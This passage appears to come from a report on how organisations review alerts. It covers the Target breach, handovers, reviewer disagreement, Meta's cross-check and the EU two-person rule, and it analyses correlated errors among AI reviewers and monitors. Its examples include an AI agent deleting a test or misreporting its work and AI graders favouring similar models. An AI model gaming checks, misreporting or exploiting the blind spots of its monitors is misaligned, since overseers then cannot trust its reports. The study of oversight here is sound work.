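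| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all its US registers |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

Target's security team in Bangalore, India, received the FireEye alerts on 30 November and notified the team at headquarters in Minneapolis, according to the Star Tribune's summary of the Businessweek story. The warning therefore seems to have reached headquarters, yet the malware stayed in place and data left the network for about two weeks. FireEye's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because centres that see many false alarms don't want software to disrupt the business by acting on one.

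The first FireEye alerts came about two days before the attackers began sending the data out, so a quick response might have prevented much of the theft. But the alerts had only a generic name, "malware.binary". The committee's staff thought analysts might have taken them for false alarms if the tool raised alarms often.

How the security team in Minneapolis responded remains in dispute. The committee's staff wrote that the team did not react to the alarms. A Target spokeswoman told the press that the team had evaluated the activity, acted on it, and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, also testified that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity (*Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2014). He said that Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day,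 that software narrowed these to a few hundred for the analysts, and that the analysts opened dozens of cases. At 300 events a day, the analysts would have seen about 1,800 in the six days from 28 November to 3 December.

Alahmadi and colleagues wrote that Target's Minneapolis centre ignored the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues wrote that it took no further action for unknown reasons. The public evidence supports the more cautious wording. If an analyst read the alert and judged it harmless, Target's failure was a misjudgement that one person working alone could have made, but if each person assumed that someone else was following it up, the failure was that nobody took responsibility for the alert.

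Responsibility for security as a whole was divided. At a Senate hearing, the committee's chairman asked Mulligan who at Target had been ultimately responsible for data security. Mulligan replied that multiple teams worked on it and reported to several executives, according to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 113-531*. The November alerts could still have had an owner, since a company can divide responsibility among executives and assign each alert to one analyst.

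### How many alerts are false?

A security operations centre can record more alerts than any team could read, so software has to select which ones people see. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre recorded over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate, and it doesn't mean the tools were wrong 99% of the time. Interviewees said many false alarms were benign triggers, in which a tool correctly detects what it was set up to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to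 keep.

Some alert rules are crude. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, but the analysts could not turn the rule off.

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because people who don't count benign triggers as false positives will report fewer false positives. Kokulu's participants also corrected their detection rules whenever they found false alarms, though one manager warned that eliminating every false alarm would also hide some real attacks. Both samples were small and non-random, so they can't show how common the problem is across the industry.

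Analysts and managers disagreed more about how well their centres worked. Among those who answered each question, 78% of managers but 33% of analysts thought their centre had too little automation. Half the managers and a fifth of the analysts said the centre responded slowly. Half the analysts criticized the way their centre measured performance, compared with 10% of managers. So few people answered that one or two different answers would change these percentages a lot.

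One manager's centre passed each incident to another team after detecting it, which made some of its performance figures inaccurate. If a centre measures response time only until it escalates a case, it can report a fast response even if nobody has stopped the attack.

### Alert fatigue and lost ownership

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention and trust after too many alerts that lead nowhere. It can affect an analyst who works alone and owns every case. Lost ownership requires at least two people, and it can happen to a rested team with few alerts. For instance, the day shift may think the night shift has taken a case, while the night shift thinks the day shift has closed it.

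A good record of each case would help a company tell alert fatigue from a failed handover. If an analyst opened an alert and dismissed it within seconds, after hundreds of similar ones, fatigue is a likely cause. If nobody opened it after an escalation, and each team believed the other had it, the handover failed. Better detection rules would help with fatigue, and a clear rule about who is responsible for an escalated alert would help with handovers. Hiring more analysts could reduce fatigue but also add handovers.

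One problem can cause the other. Some of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that analysts at outsourced centres reported almost anything suspicious to the customer because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Suppose the first-line reviewers in the running example escalate 200 doubtful flags along with the 107 they confirmed, and the doubtful ones include one of the two real problems they would otherwise have missed. The specialists can now catch that problem, but only one in 34 of the flags they receive is real, down from one in 13. If they then read escalated flags less carefully, they may miss more real problems than the extra escalations add.

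### What a good handover includes

In *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six security incident responders about shift handovers. The responders described difficulties including missing or outdated information, incidents that lasted several days, and remote work. Some used the handover mainly to point colleagues to tickets, the shared records where analysts keep the details of each case. This keeps the information in one place, but the next shift still has to know which tickets need action and who will handle them.

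The researchers drafted two guides for the interviewees to comment on. One was a checklist, and the other was a full template with spaces for pending work, the reasons for key decisions, and confirmation that the incoming team had received and understood the handover. They took ideas from an older study of NASA's mission control, nuclear power plants, and railway and ambulance dispatch centres. Staff there used methods such as repeating information back, making it obvious at a glance who was responsible for what, and delaying a handover when a situation was unstable.

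The best evidence for standard handovers comes from hospitals. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that standard protocols improved patients' outcomes and the transfer of information. Protocols with 12 or more items transferred information best. But the security staff wanted a streamlined procedure, and a long form may be impractical for a flag that takes two minutes to review. Kent and colleagues asked for opinions on their two drafts but did not measure whether either prevented lost cases.

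Analysts may also find it hard to write down why they reached a verdict. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from their workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification.

The 83% is the share of verdicts that were correct, which doesn't show how many real attacks the analysts caught. If 17 of 20 alarms were false, for example, an analyst who dismissed every one would be right 85% of the time and catch no attacks. The weak justifications are the more useful finding for handovers, because a colleague who receives a verdict without a sound reason has to trust it or start again. Trusting it means the second check is no longer independent, as with the nurse who hears the dose before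 checking it.

### Acknowledgements and backups

One way to keep an alert from getting lost between two people is to require an acknowledgement, a reply or click with which a named person accepts the alert. The sender stays responsible until the acknowledgement arrives. The sender can also see from it that the handover worked, which isn't possible with a claim in a shared queue.

The sender may not notice that a reply is missing, so software can check instead. In automatic re-escalation, the software first notifies the person on primary duty. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, it notifies a backup, and then perhaps a supervisor. Notifying people one at a time keeps two of them from each waiting for the other to respond.

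If the primary responds in time to 95% of alerts and the backup responds to 90% of those the primary misses, only 0.5% get no response. The backup is less useful if the same fault can affect both. If a rota error or messaging failure stops both from receiving 1% of alerts, about 1.5% get no response, three times as many as without the shared fault.

An analyst can acknowledge an alert just to silence it, without reviewing it. If Target's account is correct, its staff received and evaluated the activity, so a missing acknowledgement was not the problem. A second time limit, for reaching a decision or stopping the attack, covers more of the process. One manager in Kokulu's study had limits of 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks, one hour and two hours for the next two levels, and 24 and 48 hours for the rest. The centre met these limits 87% of the time. But strict limits can encourage hasty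 decisions, especially where managers judge analysts by how many tickets they close, as Alahmadi and colleagues note happens in some centres.

Re-escalating every unacknowledged flag would create another noisy queue. If reviewers in the running example fail to acknowledge 5% of the 1,000 daily flags in time, the backup gets 50 extra notifications a day, and on average only about one every two days concerns a real problem. A company could reserve automatic re-escalation for flags that might involve serious harm, and check the others at the end of each shift.

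### Merging related alerts

Merging alerts about the same event saves analysts from investigating it several times. It can also reveal a pattern that no single alert shows. Suppose one server in 10,000 is infected, and a detection tool raises an alert on 80% of infected servers and 1% of clean ones. After one alert, the chance that a server is infected is about 0.8%. If a second tool with the same accuracy also raises an alert, and the two tools' errors are unrelated, the chance rises to about 39%. An analyst who sees both alerts has good reason to investigate, but if the alerts go to different analysts, each may dismiss the one they see.

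At Target, the antivirus software and FireEye's tool had both pointed to the same server. It is not publicly known whether Target's analysts saw those alerts together. The calculation would overstate the danger if both tools reacted to the same harmless file, because their errors would be correlated.

Merging alerts can also hide a problem. If an analyst dismisses a case and the software adds later alerts to it, nobody may see them. New evidence should reopen the case or create a new one, particularly when it comes from a different tool. Software might also merge two unrelated events, and an analyst who explains one could then close both.

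Kokulu, Alahmadi, Kent and their colleagues did not test whether acknowledgements, backup duty or merging reduce misses. The strongest support for these measures is indirect. Meta's experiment showed that adding a named person speeds up code review, and the hospital studies suggest that standard handovers prevent some errors. It is reasonable to expect a benefit, but a company would have to measure its size.

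### What carries over to AI flags

Reviewers of AI flags can lose a case between people in the same way. A reviewer may confirm that an agent deleted a test and pass the flag to an engineer, who assumes that the review team will restore the file. Requiring the engineer to accept the flag, and keeping the reviewer responsible until then, would fix this for both AI flags and security alerts.

Few tools seem to cover the whole path from detection to action. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and govern AI systems in use, and found that these methods rarely connected warnings from a running system to human accountability. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, so the review is better evidence about research than about what companies do internally.

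Benign triggers also have a close equivalent among AI flags. A monitor may correctly detect that an agent is attacking a server when the attack is part of an authorized security test. The reviewer needs to know about the test, and another team may have that information. Analysts at one centre that Alahmadi and colleagues studied spent time investigating strange network traffic before learning that coworkers had installed a new security tool. The networking team, which sat beside the analysts, had not known about it either.

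A security analyst can often check an alert against other records, such as which programs were running on a server or whether the activity is continuing. A reviewer of a coding agent can similarly compare the agent's summary with the record of changed files. But a chemistry question could come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and the right decision may depend on the user's intent, which no log records. Earlier conversations might help if the reviewer can see them, but two careful reviewers could read everything available and still disagree. Better handovers would make sure that someone decides such a case, without making the decision easier.

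## What should happen when reviewers disagree?

When two reviewers reach different verdicts on a flag, the company still has to make one decision. It can act if either reviewer confirms the problem, act only if both do, or ask someone else.

### Either, both or a majority

Suppose two reviewers independently check each of the 1,000 daily flags in the running example. If the company acts whenever either reviewer confirms a flag, it catches 9.6 of the ten real problems but also acts on about 188 harmless flags. If it acts only when both confirm, it acts on about 10 harmless flags but catches just 6.4 real problems.

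The reviewers disagree on about 181 flags a day, and only 3.2 of those are real problems. The rest are false alarms that one reviewer wrongly confirmed. Split verdicts still deserve attention, because about one in 57 is a real problem, compared with one in 2,000 of the flags that both reviewers dismiss.

A third reviewer can arbitrate split cases, as happens in English breast screening. If the arbiter is as accurate as the other two reviewers and judges independently, the company catches 9.0 real problems and acts on about 28 harmless flags. A majority vote among three reviewers gives the same results, since the third vote matters only when the first two differ.

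Reviewing every flag twice would take 2,000 reviews a day, and the team can do 1,200. The company can avoid some reviews by stopping as soon as another verdict could not change the outcome. For example, if both reviewers must confirm a flag, one that the first reviewer dismisses needs no second review.

| Rule for acting | Real problems caught | Harmless flags acted on | Reviews needed with early stopping |
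|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms | 8 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Either of two confirms | 9.6 | 188 | 1,893 |
| Both of two confirm | 6.4 | 10 | 1,107 |
| Two of three confirm | 9.0 | 28 | 2,181 |

Of the rules that use more than one reviewer, the team has time only for the one that misses the most problems.

These figures also assume that every real problem is equally easy to spot. In the earlier variation, three of the ten are hard, and each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching each hard one. A majority vote among three reviewers then catches only about 7.8 of the ten, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone, because voting makes the wrong answer more likely on a flag that most reviewers get wrong.

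Escalating split cases to a specialist avoids this if the specialist can recognize what the others overlook. A specialist who catches 95% of real problems and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless flags would bring the totals to 9.4 real problems and about 13 harmless flags. But at ten minutes each, the 181 split cases would take 30 hours a day, so a company might send specialists only those that could involve serious harm.

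An arbiter or specialist also has to decide whether to read the earlier reviewers' reasons. Reading them can help her quickly find the line of the transcript that one reviewer missed, but it also makes her verdict less independent, although two opposing opinions should sway her less than a single one.

Meta uses majority voting for some posts on Facebook and Instagram, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Its Dynamic Multi Review system sends a case back for further reviews until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it could do. This concentrates reviewers' time where a mistake would matter most, but Meta's description gives no figures on how much more accurate the decisions are.

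### Matching the rule to the action

The best rule depends on how the harm from a missed problem, M, compares with the harm from a wrong action, F. Moving from "both must confirm" to a majority of three catches 2.56 more problems a day and adds about 18 wrong actions. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, that is worthwhile if M is more than about seven times F. Moving from a majority to "either can confirm" catches only 0.64 more problems a day and adds about 160 wrong actions, so it is worthwhile only if M is more than about 250 times F.

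If the action is a closer look at the transcript, an unnecessary one wastes a few minutes, and M could easily be 250 times as large, so one confirmation should be enough. A ban can cut an innocent customer off from work that depends on the account, and a mistaken report to the police can do irreparable harm. The company has good reason to require agreement before taking these actions.

The flags that might justify a severe action are often the worst ones to miss. If one reviewer thinks that an agent is attacking another company's systems and the other disagrees, waiting for agreement could let the attack continue. The company can instead pause the agent when one reviewer confirms the flag, and ban the customer only after a second person agrees. In the example, that would pause the sessions behind 9.6 real problems and 188 harmless flags. Nearly all of these pauses would interrupt legitimate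 work, so they are tolerable only if somebody settles the disagreements quickly.

Meta's recent figures suggest how this trade-off works on a large scale. The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then began to require more certainty before removing a post, in some cases through several reviews. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Because the company also switched off some error-prone software and raised other systems' thresholds, we can't tell from these figures how much the extra reviews contributed to either change.

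### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will forbid organizations to act on a match from certain biometric identification systems unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These reviewers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If they disagree, the organization may not act on the match.

The rule concerns remote identification, where an AI system identifies someone without that person's active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a system that identifies a person in a CCTV picture by comparing it with pictures from the internet. The Commission does not count a camera at a stadium entrance as remote if people have to step in front of it. Systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be are also excluded. The rule therefore does not apply to most AI flags, but it is a clear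 example of a law that treats a wrong match as worse than a missed one.

In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check for some of the people who need it most.

The rule is not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and those covering biometric identification will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

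Article 14(5) does not require hiding the first person's verdict from the second. The word "separately" implies that each must carry out a check, but the second person can do that after hearing what the first decided. In the running example, requiring two independent confirmations cuts wrong actions from 99 to about 10. If the second reviewer simply copied the first, the number would stay at 99, and the log would still show two confirmations. An organization that wants an independent second opinion will have to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, though both will still start from the same machine match.

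### Meta's cross-check programme

Requiring agreement also takes time, and the company has to decide what happens to the flagged item meanwhile. Meta normally acts on a post once its software or a reviewer finds that it breaks the rules. To avoid removing harmless posts, its cross-check programme has more people look at posts from selected users, such as politicians, celebrities, journalists and business partners, before acting. In October 2021 the programme covered about 660,000 users, pages and other entities.

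The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* examined the system in 2022. The Board is a body outside Meta that reviews the company's moderation decisions. It found that a post from a listed user could go through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a reviewer identifies the post as breaking the rules.
2. A regional team that knows the language and local context reviews it.
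3. A specialist team reviews it and can authorize its removal.
4. The specialist team may consult policy, legal and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, senior leadership decides.

If a reviewer at any stage found that the post did not break the rules, the process ended and the post stayed up. This is the "both must confirm" rule applied to more people. If each later review independently recognizes 80% of violations, a post that breaks the rules has a 64% chance of removal after two more reviews and a 41% chance after four.

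Posts also stayed up while they waited for a final decision, which Meta told the Board took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The longest wait was 222 days. Late removal prevents little harm because posts get most of their views when they are new. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that a video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed a review backlog.

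In 2021, Meta had added a second branch, open to posts by any user. Software picked out posts that the company might be about to remove by mistake and queued them for another review. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. When reviewers reached these posts, they reversed 70% to 80% of the original decisions, so the Board thought it highly likely that the time limit was causing many wrongful removals.

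Posts from listed users stayed up until someone made a decision, while other posts came down if nobody decided in time. A queue for AI flags also needs a default for when time runs out. The default could depend on the type of flag. For example, an agent that may be attacking a server could stay paused, while one flagged over a deleted test could be released.

A company can also act first and correct mistakes later. According to a document in CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law, Meta has a separate queue for posts it may have removed wrongly, but reviewers look at them only when they have time. Acting first prevents harm during the wait, but mistakes become permanent if nobody does the second review.

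The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove potentially severe violations during the extra reviews and provide enough reviewers to avoid a backlog. It also criticized Meta for not showing that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the delays led to better decisions.

### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra reviews were finished and would look for other ways to limit harm during the wait. It also promised to clear the backlog for listed users.

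By mid-2023 it had done so, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). For 90% of the cases created in the first half of that year, the time to a final outcome was 96% shorter than in the previous six months. That would cut a five-day wait to about five hours. But the figure leaves out the other 10%, which could include the longest waits. Meta also shortened a separate list of exemptions from particular rules by 55%.

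Meta refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received during the extra reviews, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm from delay. It also declined to mark which accounts were on the lists. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still expanding the programme and had not finished the public criteria for joining it. Software now sends some listed users for re-evaluation if their posts often break the rules.

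Meta has also put more resources into majority voting. In March 2025, it asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users, and the changes that followed included more investment in Dynamic Multi Review (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta's most specialized reviewers continued to review highly sensitive posts, such as those related to activism and journalism.

### Disagreeing about what the policy means

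Some disagreements come from error. One reviewer reads the record of changed files and sees that the agent deleted a test, while the other reads only the agent's summary. Once both have seen the record, they should agree. Rereading the transcript won't settle other disagreements, because both reviewers already know exactly what the agent did. For example, they may disagree about whether deleting an obsolete test without asking breaks the company's rules.

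Voting won't settle it well either. Suppose that 40% of a company's reviewers think such a deletion breaks the rules and 60% think it doesn't. A random panel of three would confirm the flag 35% of the time. Two panels judging identical sessions would reach different outcomes about 46% of the time, or 43% with panels of five. The outcome depends mostly on who is on the panel, even though no one has misread anything.

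A company can distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about rules by asking reviewers to record what happened and which rule applies, along with their verdict. If reviewers disagree about what happened, someone should check the evidence. If they disagree only about the rule, the flag should go to a person with the authority to interpret it, and every reviewer can then use that person's answer as a guide.

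Meta's cross-check program shows how easily a company can confuse policy differences with mistakes. Depending on the period, the extra reviews overturned between 30% and 90% of the original decisions on listed users' posts. This is not the first reviewers' error rate, because Meta's specialist team could consider context that ordinary reviewers had to ignore. A first reviewer could follow instructions perfectly and still be overruled. The specialists could also leave up a newsworthy post even though it broke the rules. Meta has since noted that overturn rates omit decisions based on exceptions like this, so they don't capture every time the extra reviews changed the outcome.

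The overturn rate for posts that software selected is probably closer to a measure of error, because most of them never reached the specialists. But the software chose those posts partly because they looked like mistakes, so a 70% overturn rate among them does not mean 70% of all Meta's removals were wrong.

Changing how reviewers apply a policy can also distort a company's statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an apparent rise in nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to new training and review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples behind the estimate. A company that clarifies its rules for AI flags could see a similar jump in confirmed problems even if its models' behaviour hasn't changed. Reviewing a sample of old flags under the new rules would show how much of the jump came from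 the rule change.

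## Do AI reviewers avoid these failures?

A company can avoid some of these failures by using AI reviewers. Software can assign each flag to one AI reviewer, and to another if the first returns no verdict, so hard flags don't have to wait for a volunteer and two reviewers don't open the same flag by accident. But AI reviewers checking the same flag often make the same mistakes, so they may not catch each other's errors. AI agents that share a job can also leave a problem alone because it lies outside their own part of the work.

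### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Correlated errors make a panel less useful than its size suggests, and the effective number of reviewers measures the loss. Suppose k reviewers check the same flags, and each verdict counts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The correlation between two reviewers is 0 if knowing that one was wrong doesn't help predict whether the other was, and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Let r be the average correlation over all pairs.

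If each reviewer's errors have variance v, the average of all k has a variance of (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of n independent reviewers has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

When r = 0, the panel is equivalent to k independent reviewers, and when r = 1, it is equivalent to one. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.4, a hundred reviewers are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

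In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven companies. On the main test their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Panels of five already averaged 1.96, so four more judges added very little.

### What the panel got right and wrong

In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

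Kohli repeated the comparison on three other sets of 1,000 items. The last column of the table shows how the majority vote did in a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
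| The same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A company may not know which judge is best, so a panel could still protect it from picking a bad one. But even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the sentence pairs in the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if they had erred independently. A company that closed every flag its nine AI reviewers unanimously dismissed would therefore be taking a much larger risk than it would with nine independent reviewers.

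More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. A method that gave more weight to judges with better records reached 72.2% accuracy on the main test, and one that estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement reached only 70.7%. Across the four sets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's real and simulated accuracy. A third method closed 21% on one set but did worse than a plain majority on another. No weighting of the votes can recover an answer that few or none of the judges gave, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

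Rewording the instructions or changing the order of the possible answers also did not make the judges' errors less correlated. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Human annotators seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten of them were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three sets with human labels. By the formula, that implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, so nine people would be equivalent to roughly 3.9 to 5.5. This comparison is rough, because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item and did not track individuals across items. The same pool of people also supplied the correct answers. Professional reviewers who share a manual and a trainer may think more alike than these annotators.

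*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a larger difference between AI models and humans in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

### Newer models and more varied panels

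Developers have since replaced the models on Kohli's panel, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best model correctly answered 83.6% of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so neither voting nor picking one model's answer could have scored above 94.8%. In practice, combining the models rarely did better than using the best one alone.

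Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs can hide how often a whole panel fails. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of real problems and that every pair misses 4% together, as would happen by chance. The correlations are then zero, and the formula gives a count of three fully independent reviewers. Yet all three could miss as many as 4% of problems together, or none, depending on whether the pairs' shared misses fall on the same problems. Full independence would give 0.8%. In the mathematics test, a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the real figure, though seventeen problems are too few to measure the difference precisely.

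The problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right, so the researchers used a measure of similarity that removes this effect. A simple version compares two models with independent models of the same accuracy. Independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

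By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The models they tested are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from transcripts, so the trend may differ for today's AI reviewers, although the newest models in Chen's test still failed together.

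Similarity also affects how one AI model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the analysis accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An AI reviewer that resembles the agent it is checking may likewise accept the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too.

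Choosing reviewers from different developers seems an obvious remedy, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and the correlation between these errors is r, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

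The same formula works for flags. If two reviewers each miss 20% of real problems, the share they both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r. That is 4% if the reviewers are independent and 10.3% with Kohli's correlation of 0.391. At that correlation, adding a second AI reviewer for every flag in the running example would raise the daily catch from 8 real problems to about 9.0, compared with 9.6 if the reviewers were independent.

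Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models with publicly available parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that infer a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

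This follows from the formula. In the example, lowering r from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the share of problems that both reviewers miss from 10.4% to 8.8%. Keeping r at 0.4 but cutting each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15% reduces it to 7.4%. A company that picks an unusual but less accurate model as its second reviewer can therefore let more problems through, even if r falls.

Some panels are worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that judged product data for online shops. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independence than a new prompt. Chen likewise found that mixing models of similar accuracy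 beat repeated answers from the best one, by about three percentage points on average. When the models differed in accuracy, a majority vote tended to do worse than the best model, because weaker models could outvote it.

Even very different models can make the same mistake if they lack the same evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code reviewers need both different training and an outside statement of what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer from another company still cannot notice a missing requirement if it sees only the code. For the session with the deleted test, the outside reference would be the user's original request and the record of changed files.

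A company can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked a model about each claim and its opposite separately. A reviewer that accepts both "the agent converted every test" and "the agent left a test unconverted" must be wrong about one of them, and if two reviewers accept both, they share a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check identified between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers. It missed the rest because both models had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

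### One reader, many flags

AI models can also agree because they have read one another's answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits the same formula to AI models that debate a question and to published results for human groups. The correlations were 0.56 to 0.85 for the models and 0.02 to 0.35 for the people. Five debating models would therefore be worth between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. The paper compares this pattern to the falling output of human groups but does not treat it as social loafing. Each model may be doing its full share of the work but repeating what the others have already done.

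A single AI reviewer can carry an error from one flag to the next. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed referees' comments on scientific papers, reading all the comments on each paper in a single conversation. When several comments on one paper raised a similar concern about replication, the model rated them all as significant with nearly identical reasoning, while experts consistently rated them as marginal. The model seems to have reused its judgement of the first comment for the rest. An AI reviewer that receives 50 flags from a company in one conversation risks repeating one misjudgement many times. Starting a new conversation for each flag would avoid this, but the reviewer would have to reread any shared background each time.

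### When people share one AI finding

An AI finding can make human reviewers agree in much the same way. In the advertising study, Agarwaal and colleagues had five of the firm's own reviewers check 120 advertisements, containing 562 scenes, with an AI judge's findings on screen. The reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about the product. But on 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46.

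The two figures come from different sets of scenes, so they don't show that the reviewers accepted many false alarms. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that precision rises when defects are more common, and defects were probably more common in the reviewed advertisements, where the judge flagged 70% of scenes compared with 47% in the other set. If the judge's error rates were the same in both sets, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Accepting 75% of the flags would then be slightly cautious.

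Other evidence suggests that reviewers trust AI findings too much. On 60 of the advertisements, the majority of reviewers who saw AI findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who worked without the findings marked an average of 26%. The data can't show how much of this difference came from reviewers accepting false alarms, and the same is true for the one reviewer who checked these advertisements both with and without the findings.

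The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation, perhaps because a listener can quickly check a spoken word. Among product findings, they accepted 90% about garbled text but 61% about shape, colour or markings. People may defer less to an AI finding when they can easily test it themselves, and a verdict on a long agent transcript is much harder to test.

The study was small, with five reviewers, 20 products and one firm, and only two people worked without the findings. It was also about advertisements, where a reviewer loses little by accepting a false alarm. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about scientific referees who receive AI suggestions, and calls for studies of whether they catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

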